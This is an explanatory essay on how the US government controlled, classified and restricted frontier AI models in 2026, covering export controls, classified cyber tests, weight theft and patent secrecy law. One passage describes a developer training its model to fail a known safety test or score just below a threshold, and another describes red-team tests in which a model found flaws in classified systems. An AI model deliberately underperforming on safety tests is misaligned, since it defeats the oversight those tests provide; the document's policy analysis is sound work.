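# Government secrecy and national security control of powerful AI systems, and the conflict with the researchers who build them

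## Who controls a powerful AI system, and what can be kept secret

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, a company runs vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its output. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. In the United States, private companies do this work, chiefly Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and SpaceX. The federal government is a customer, a tester and a rule-maker.

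The company therefore controls the model day to day. Customers send requests over the internet to computers that hold the weights and never receive the weights, so the company can filter a request, refuse a customer or switch the model off. The Commerce Department had to rely on this control in June 2026, when it forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access to two of its models without a licence. Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, and disabled both models for all users worldwide.

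Some developers give up this control by publishing their models' weights. The Chinese company Z.ai did this in June 2026, when it released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology records the release on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Anyone with the hardware can now run GLM-5.2, and neither Z.ai nor any government can recall it.

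US officials also use a narrower term, "covered frontier model". Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires agencies to write a classified test of how well AI models can break into computer systems or defend them. A model above the test's threshold becomes a covered frontier model, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models those are. The test covers only these cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous knowledge of virology but little ability to find software flaws would fall outside the term. The timing suggests that this focus was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had previewed two months earlier. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own count, the model has found thousands of software vulnerabilities.

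### Five kinds of secret

Five things about a frontier model can stay secret: its weights, its training methods, its test results, the discoveries people make with it, and how customers use it.

Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights gets the finished model without paying for the training. In 2024 the National Security Agency advised organisations to encrypt their weights and store the keys in a separate hardware security module, as IT Brew reported in *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024).

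Training methods are harder to keep secret. They include the choice of data, the order of the training stages and the many small tricks that make a large training run succeed, and employees who change jobs take much of this knowledge with them. A competitor can also get some of the benefit without learning the methods, through distillation, in which it asks someone else's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A firm that sells public access to its model can therefore lose part of the value of its weights and methods even if it keeps both secret. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cyber defence agency CISA warned that companies based in China were distilling US models on an industrial scale.

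Test results show what a model can do and where its safeguards fail, so they are useful to both defenders and attackers. Officials can withhold them without invoking any secrecy law. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems as part of a NIST programme and found 139 new ways around the safeguards. The report was never published. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the motive was to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays these accounts and adds that NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

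AI discoveries became a public issue in December 2026, when three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had told them of findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, the mathematics that scrambles messages so outsiders cannot read them. The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had attended a briefing and wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet," in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Keeping a discovery secret differs from guarding a file because another team with another model may make the same discovery independently, and nobody can say how long that will take.

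How a government uses a model can stay hidden even from the company that made it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. After reports that the military had used Claude in a raid, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Department of War.

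### How official secrecy works

Companies protect their secrets with locks, passwords and employment contracts. Governments have a stronger tool because they can classify information, which means formally marking it secret so that only authorised people may see it. A clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a particular person with classified information. Clearance alone gives little access, because the "need to know" rule limits cleared people to what their assigned tasks require. An agency may also place its most sensitive work in a compartment, which is closed even to cleared people who have not been admitted to it.

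Suppose an engineer has spent a year training a model, and the NSA runs its classified test on it. Without a clearance, she may not see the test questions, and she may never learn in detail how her model scored. If she has a clearance and the agency asks her to help interpret the results, she may see her model's answers but not those of a rival's model, because her task does not require them. If an intelligence agency then exploits a software flaw that her model found, that operation may be kept in a compartment, and she will not know that it exists. The June order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies.

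The government can also revoke a security clearance. In August 2025, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist and a leading AI expert, lost his despite a personal plea from the agency's acting director, according to The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Ignored Plea From NSA Official to Not Fire Top Mind*, which cites reporting by The New York Times. The Times found no evidence that he had mishandled classified data.

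Much of what officials keep secret about AI may not be classified. The June order requires a classified test, but it also called for a voluntary framework under which companies submit models for review, and it did not designate that framework as classified. The administration finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described it in September as confidential, and added that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The difference matters to researchers because leaking classified material can be a crime, whereas breaking a confidentiality agreement usually leads to a civil lawsuit or a lost job.

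### Officials, managers and researchers

Three groups have a hand in these decisions, and they want different things.

Security officials want to keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile states and criminals, and to use them early for defence. The June order serves both aims. It commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and invites companies to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

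Company managers answer to investors and customers. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, according to KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026). By June Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as The Straits Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Managers in that position want to sell to the government but fear that it will control their access to other customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing in June, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. OpenAI had nevertheless delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls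 on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The researchers and engineers who build the models tend to want to publish their work, check one another's results and have some say in what the work is for. They do not all oppose government involvement, and some have asked for more of it. CBS News reported that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The White House had shown little interest in this kind of action.

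Managers do not reliably speak for their staff either. Google employees protested in 2018 against the Pentagon's use of the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Executives across the industry later sought closer ties with the government. Amazon and Microsoft competed for defence business, and in 2025 more chief executives pledged to cooperate with the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *Trump directs US agencies to toss Anthropic's AI*. Managers at different companies do not always act together, either. In February 2026, within hours of Trump banning Anthropic's products from federal agencies, OpenAI announced that it would supply its own AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, KIOS reported.

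### The agencies

Five American bodies do most of the government's part:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The Commerce Department administers export controls on civilian technology with possible military uses, and in June 2026 it applied them to access to an AI model, a step that Mondaq calls novel.
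- The Pentagon runs the armed forces and buys AI for them.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House cyber office, advises the president on cyber security and coordinates the other agencies' work on it.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of NIST and so of the Commerce Department, signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of their models.

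Trump gave the Department of Defense the name Department of War by executive order, according to PPC Land. Congress has not agreed to the change, so Gellis and Masnick refuse to use the new name in *supply chain risk*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt. CAISSI was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, until autumn 2026. In late September, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the order gives "SI" the existing legal definition of AI, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

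CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST has issued guidance from the centre, under its new name, on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models. The centre seems to have stopped publishing only its reports on how safely particular systems perform.

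Government agencies can disagree about the same company. At the start of September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune". Emil Michael of the Pentagon then said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, as FedScoop reported in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). That designation marks a supplier as a security danger and excludes it from certain government work.

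### The main events of 2026

- 27 February: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over limits on military use, and the Pentagon announces a supply-chain risk designation, KIOS reported.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on classified cyber tests and voluntary early access to models, in the text that the Federal Register printed.
- 12 June: the Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national may use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Straits Times.
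- 30 June: Anthropic announces that the department has lifted these controls, CNA reported.
- Early August: a White House official confirms that the voluntary testing framework is complete and gives no details of it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- 29 September: Trump and leaders of six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Indian Defense News describes in *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).
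- 2 December: the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office publish their warning about AI and encryption, as The Paypers reported.

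## The security case for secrecy and control

Officials who want to keep parts of frontier AI secret, or to restrict who may use it, give five main reasons: to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, to gain time to repair weaknesses, to stay ahead of rival states, and to prevent developers from preparing for a safety test in advance. The fullest written versions of these arguments come mostly from philosophers, policy researchers and people who have worked in the industry.

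The security arguments support different measures. For example, a government worried about theft has reason to protect model weights better, but not to stop researchers from publishing test results.

### Preventing the theft of weights

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use the model without paying for training, which costs far more than running it, and without the developer's filters and monitoring. If the model is dangerous in the wrong hands and hostile states can steal it, developers must guard the weights far more closely than ordinary company data, with the government's help if necessary.

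RAND (2024), an American research organisation, supplied evidence for most of these premises. It cited reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion, unpatched software and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the missing defences might take about five years to build.

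Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, called it "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND published an interim version of the report in 2023, so the events of 2026 roughly match his prediction.

Protecting model weights does not require much secrecy, however. RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, watching for disloyal insiders and paying outsiders to test the system by attacking it. A company can do all this and still publish its research and test results. RAND published its own list of 38 attack methods. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because the files are terabytes in size and few employees need to read them in full.

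Ideas are much harder to guard than model weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies urgently needed to protect their algorithmic secrets from China as well as their weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that such secrets are valuable because a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model. The thief still needs the chips and engineers to use the method.

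But a valuable method may fit into a few sentences, and experts at RAND's workshop warned that it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. To keep it from the most capable states, a company might have to divide its staff into closed groups, build shielded facilities, vet employees to government standards and restrict their travel and communication. These measures would slow the research the company is trying to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not judge which ideas justify these measures. Anyone who extends the theft argument from weights to ideas has to make that judgement for each idea.

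### Keeping dangerous abilities from attackers

Some AI models can help people do harm that they could not do on their own. Fewer people will misuse such a model if fewer people have it, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The government should therefore restrict access first and relax the limits when it knows more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes this position towards "rogue actors" and proposes keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

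A restriction can be worthwhile even if it fails against the strongest attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves, a range of skill they call the "Goldilocks zone". A competent criminal gang falls inside this zone, while a large intelligence service may be above it and an ordinary vandal below it.

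Anthropic acted on similar reasoning in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Its previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" of flaws. The model could also write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

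Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that this took only hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source.

Later that month, a US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

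The exercise was a red-team test, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find their weaknesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) emphasises that nobody has claimed an outsider broke in. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, had quoted Warner on social media. He later said the quotation was accurate but had lost crucial context as it spread, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

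Neither version is well supported. Warner was repeating a private conversation, and the correction comes from one unnamed official. The difference matters because an attacker who has found a flaw still needs a working exploit and a way to reach the system. But even the narrower account is worrying, because it has Mythos finding weaknesses within hours in some of the best-protected systems in the country. Warner wanted to make testing before release mandatory, as The Next Web notes, and did not use the story to argue for secrecy.

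Restricting a model helps only if attackers cannot get something similar elsewhere. After the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, more than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the administration. They said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", KIRO 7 reported. Many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They thought it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason while America's adversaries were advancing.

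The signatories are not neutral, because their companies want access to such tools. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, had judged Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. The signatories and the institute could both be right if competitors caught up quickly.

People also get around restrictions, which block defenders as well as attackers. Cynthia Kaiser, a former official in the FBI's cyber division, noted that hackers already buy American identities on the black market to access restricted models. Unauthorised users may also have reached Mythos through a contractor in April, despite Anthropic's limited release, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary that should be treated with caution. The June order locked out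 even the British institute, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that if every researcher sees no point in withholding what somebody else will soon publish, nobody withholds anything. They advise researchers to ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is harder for a government to use than for a scientific community, because Washington can bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese open-weight developers such as Z.ai. The case for denying access is therefore strongest while American companies are well ahead, and it weakens with each comparable model that appears abroad.

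### Gaining time for repairs

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If both get it on the same day, attackers may exploit flaws before defenders have fixed them. Defenders should therefore get it first. Computer security specialists have long handled individual flaws in a similar way, telling the software's maker privately and publishing only after a delay. The executive order of June 2026 applies this idea to whole models and provides for up to 30 days of early government access.

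The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can fix the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. There is hardly any remedy for nuclear weapons, and a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb without helping anyone build a better bunker.

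Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that openness helps defenders less in AI than in computer security. AI misuse often exploits social habits that people cannot easily change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive. Mythos is different because it finds software flaws, which people can often patch quickly. By their reasoning, a head start for defenders should be unusually useful here.

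The people who get the head start may not use it for repairs. The NSA also spies on foreign computers, so it has a reason to leave some flaws unfixed. It has used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The officials who described this work to Bloomberg did not say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew of them. It is also unclear whether any part of the administration has used Mythos to attack anyone. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agency is using its extra time to make Microsoft's customers safer. A rule requiring the agency to report each flaw to the software's maker by a fixed date would answer much of this objection.

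### How long a secret lasts

A delay also fails if somebody else finds the same thing before the repair is complete. A simple calculation illustrates the timescales, using an assumed figure of four months.

Suppose that rivals rediscover a secret result at a constant rate and take four months on average. "Constant" means that the chance of rediscovery in the coming week is the same however long the secret has already lasted. The chance that the result is still secret after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/4), which gives these values:

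| Time since the discovery | Chance that it is still secret |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 78% |
| 3 months | 47% |
| 6 months | 22% |
| 12 months | 5% |
| 24 months | 0.2% |

If defenders can repair a flaw in one month, rivals will on average know the secret for only about three and a half days of that month. If the defenders instead have to replace equipment over three years, rivals will learn the secret after four months on average, and the defenders will be exposed for the remaining 32 months.

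A month's delay can thus allow enough time for many software patches, but not for work that takes years, such as replacing the encryption in the world's computers. Secrecy may even lengthen such work, because people who have not heard of a weakness have no reason to start.

The average time before a rival succeeds depends heavily on how many rivals there are. If three independent teams would each need a year on average, the first will succeed in four months on average. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an AI method stays valuable its "shelf life", which depends partly on how soon somebody else discovers it. They think some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

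The rate is unlikely to be constant either. Rivals who learn that a result exists know where to look, and better models speed up everyone's search. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full weights for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version later that year. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same.

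The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Analysts usually measure it by comparing benchmark scores. The lag is different from the rediscovery time, so it is not a sound basis for estimating how long an AI secret lasts. A lag of four months, for example, would not by itself show that the table above describes the real world.

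One reason is that a rival can privately reach the same result, ending the secret, before anybody publishes a model and ends the open-weight lag. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. If the source was right, a rival had nearly caught up before the public had heard of Mythos Preview. The open-weight lag would not have shown this, because neither company was going to publish its weights.

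The open-weight lag is a poor guide to how long a particular discovery will stay secret. It can be too short an estimate because open-weight developers read published papers and can distil the closed models that companies sell, so their progress does not show how long they would need to rediscover something that nobody had published or sold. It can also be too long, because it describes the general ability of whole models. A weaker model or a patient person might find a single software flaw well before anyone publishes a model as capable as the one that first found it. The lag is useful for predicting when anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best, which matters a great deal to the argument about denying access.

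### Keeping a lead over a rival state

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and careful version of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He supposes that a developer has built a very powerful system and needs six more months to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead can take the six months and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead can do so only if it is willing to let a less careful competitor overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one, because a developer in a close race cannot accept the handicap.

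Publishing code and methods narrows the gap between competitors, because everyone then works from the same ideas. The leader should therefore stop publishing as the race nears its end.

Bostrom wrote about developers in general, so his argument supports American secrecy only if the United States would be more careful than its rivals. Aschenbrenner added that premise, arguing that America needed a comfortable lead over China to leave room for safety work. He expected the government to end up running a single national project.

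Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a rival with an eighth of the leader's computing power would need three halvings, or two years, to be able to train a model as good as the leader's present one. If it stole the leader's newest methods, it would get some of that progress at once. The RAND researchers cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were competitive with leading American ones although the company reported using about a tenth of the computing power or less. They attribute this at least partly to better algorithms, and warn that DeepSeek's published cost left out its earlier research and experiments.

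The most serious objection is that a large lead may provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. If they are right, a government cannot rely on secrecy to protect its project until it wins. Secrecy could even make an attack more likely, because a rival that cannot see the leader's progress may assume the worst.

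This is a forecast about how states will behave, and no state has yet tested it. The same three writers want states to compete economically and militarily and to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, so the forecast is not an argument for publishing everything. A government could accept their whole position and still guard its companies' model weights, provided it did not use them to seek dominance.

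Bostrom's own argument also has a weakness. A lead allows a developer to pause but does not ensure that it will. A company or government with a year's lead might spend the year making its system more powerful. Secrecy would then have made the future more dependent on one small group without improving safety.

Bostrom thought one advantage of openness was that it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He also thought that developers should share their safety techniques, so long as this did not reveal too much else, and that they should generally be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. His argument supports secrecy about code and methods late in the race, but gives very little support to secrecy about safety research or a developer's intentions.

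### Preventing developers from preparing for a test

The case for the classified benchmark in the June order is that a safety test is useful only if its results reflect what the model can do. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, or to score just below the threshold for restrictions, while leaving its dangerous abilities largely intact. A hostile state that saw the questions would learn which abilities American officials fear most. On this argument, the government should keep the questions, and perhaps the threshold, secret.

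An experiment with fake news gives some indirect support for keeping safety tests secret. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes false news articles, and a detector for them. When they removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe argue from this against making a detector freely available, since an attacker could use it to discard every article it catches. A developer with a copy of a safety test could similarly adjust its model until it passed. The comparison is imperfect because a detector judges a piece of text, while a safety test has to measure what a whole model can do.

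However, outsiders cannot check a secret test. The questions may be too easy or the threshold badly chosen, and the officials who wrote the test may not notice. Bostrom thought that developers would fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. He suggested that outside experts could correct this bias. Officials who write a test could have the same bias, especially if they rarely learn which dangerous models it missed.

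Shevlane and Dafoe describe the legal scholar Peter Swire's comparison of minefields and open-source software. An army gains little by revealing where it has laid its mines, because outsiders can teach it nothing about them. Open-source developers gain by publishing their code, because outsiders find flaws that programmers then repair. The exact questions in a safety test are like the minefield, since they lose their value once a developer has seen them. But publishing the test's method could improve it, because outside researchers could point out that the test measures the wrong abilities or that its scores change when someone rephrases the questions.

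An agency could keep its test questions secret while publishing how it chose them, what kinds of ability they cover and how reliable the scores are. It could also tell each developer which abilities took its model over the threshold, because a developer told only that its model failed would not know what to fix.

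## When the law can make private research secret

An agency can keep its own test questions secret because its officials wrote them. But a company makes its own model and usually pays for it, so the US government generally cannot classify that work, even if publishing it would be dangerous. The two important exceptions are nuclear weapons information, which is secret by law whoever produces it, and inventions in patent applications, which the Patent Office can forbid the inventor to disclose.

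### What officials may classify

The main rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They were still in force on 17 August 2026, when ISOO (2026), the federal office that oversees classification, issued a notice about appeals under them. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has been given the legal authority to classify, which starts with the president and passes down in writing.
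- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include weapons, cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

The condition about ownership and control usually determines whether private AI research can be classified. Suppose a company finds a way to train models at a tenth of the usual cost. The method is a scientific matter relating to national security, and an official could easily describe the damage that would result if a rival state learned it. But if the company paid for the work itself and no agency controls the method, no official may classify it.

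"Control" is the vaguest word in the test, and it could be read to cover an agency's copy of a model it has borrowed to examine. An earlier White House order, from 1995, used the same test and defined control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information. Under that definition, borrowing a model does not make it classifiable, because the company originated it.

The government can meet the condition for classification by paying for the work. An agency that commissions a model or buys its weights may classify what it has acquired. In the single national project that Leopold Aschenbrenner expected, almost everything the researchers produced would meet the condition from the start.

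Officials also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security". If they seriously doubt that information needs classifying, they must not classify it. These limits are weaker than they look, because an official decides what is "clearly related" and the rule about doubt gives nobody a right to go to court. An intelligence analyst could see a way to build better cyber weapons in a paper on efficient training that its author considers basic science. The rule about ownership protects private researchers much more.

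### Nuclear information is born secret

Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information is secret from the moment it is created, whoever creates it, even if nobody marks it as secret. Lawyers call this information "born secret", and the Act calls it "Restricted Data". It includes all data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them, and the use of these materials to produce energy. It does not include data that the government has declassified.

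Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. The government could not have done this under the executive order, because Phillips was a student working on his own.

Phillips did not commit a crime by having the idea, because the Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that the data will have that effect. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment for those who act with intent and ten years for those who only have reason to believe. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop somebody who is about to break the law.

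The doctrine does not cover other dangerous knowledge. A model's instructions for making a virus more infectious are not Restricted Data, and neither is a new attack on encryption, no matter how much harm they could do.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of a defence agency notifies the office that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents issues a secrecy order, according to the regulation quoted in BlueIron IP's *What is a Secrecy Order in patent law?*. The defence agency decides whether publication would be harmful, and no judge has to approve the order beforehand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains that these orders can apply even to inventors who received no government support.

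Secrecy orders differ in severity, and the Patent Office described three types in a Federal Register notice (2025). The mildest prevents disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export. Another requires the inventor to handle classified technical data in the application like any other classified material. A general order covers the remaining cases, including those from agencies outside the Pentagon.

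A secrecy order lasts a year, and the government can renew it a year at a time, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms*. The Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. During a war or declared national emergency, orders can remain in force without annual renewal until some months after the war or emergency ends.

The latest available count is 6,543 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2025. The figure appears in Breaking Silence Press' *The Patent That Disappeared* (2026), a self-published history that credits it to the Federation of American Scientists. It is consistent with the federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which uses Patent Office statistics and gives a total of 6,471 for a year earlier.

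| Year to 30 September | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 |

The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year (IPWatchdog, *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 2025), so roughly one in 6,000 led to a secrecy order in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) found that most orders have covered inventions developed with government support. The table shows that the government now rarely uses them against people working alone. The NSA, which used them against cryptographers in 1978, sponsored only two new orders between 2020 and 2024.

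An inventor who deliberately breaks a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both, and may lose the right to the patent. An inventor who obeys can claim compensation, but it is hard to get. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied in 2007 to patent a fluid spray that would protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order in 2009, and they received their patent in 2015, after suing. They settled for $63,000 that December, according to papers listed by the Federation of American Scientists.

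An inventor would normally prove a loss by showing that somebody wanted to buy or license the invention, but the order forbids the inventor to disclose it to buyers. Hattem Beydoun, a lawyer who has represented inventors in such cases, called this a Catch-22 in a letter quoted by Breaking Silence Press. He has an interest in the argument, but the problem follows directly from the rules.

An AI company can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Companies already keep many training methods as trade secrets, and model weights are useful without a patent. Secrecy orders are therefore most dangerous to university researchers and to start-ups that need patents to attract investors. Nobody outside the government can tell how many orders concern AI, because the current criteria are secret, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 2018.

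### What Directive 189 protects

University researchers often cite National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. It set a federal policy of leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Under the directive, if national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify them rather than place vaguer restrictions on work it has left unclassified. President George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

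The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development. A professor with a federal grant who studies how neural networks learn would usually qualify. An Anthropic team training a commercial model would not, because the company pays for the work and does not plan to publish the details.

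The professor could not rely completely on the directive either. It states a policy and leaves existing statutes in place, so export law and the Atomic Energy Act still apply. A president can also change it without Congress. Researchers have a good argument when they cite it to a funding agency, but it is of little use in court.

### The constitutional limit

Under the First Amendment, American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban, but it did not rule out prior restraint in other cases.

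Eight years later, the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* under the Atomic Energy Act. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and written an article for the magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that much of the information was public. It objected because he had brought together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", as Zhang and Henderson recount.

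Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication in March 1979. He held that the Act could apply to a magazine and that the government had shown a danger of grave and irreparable harm. He thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they dealt with past events, while Morland's article might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

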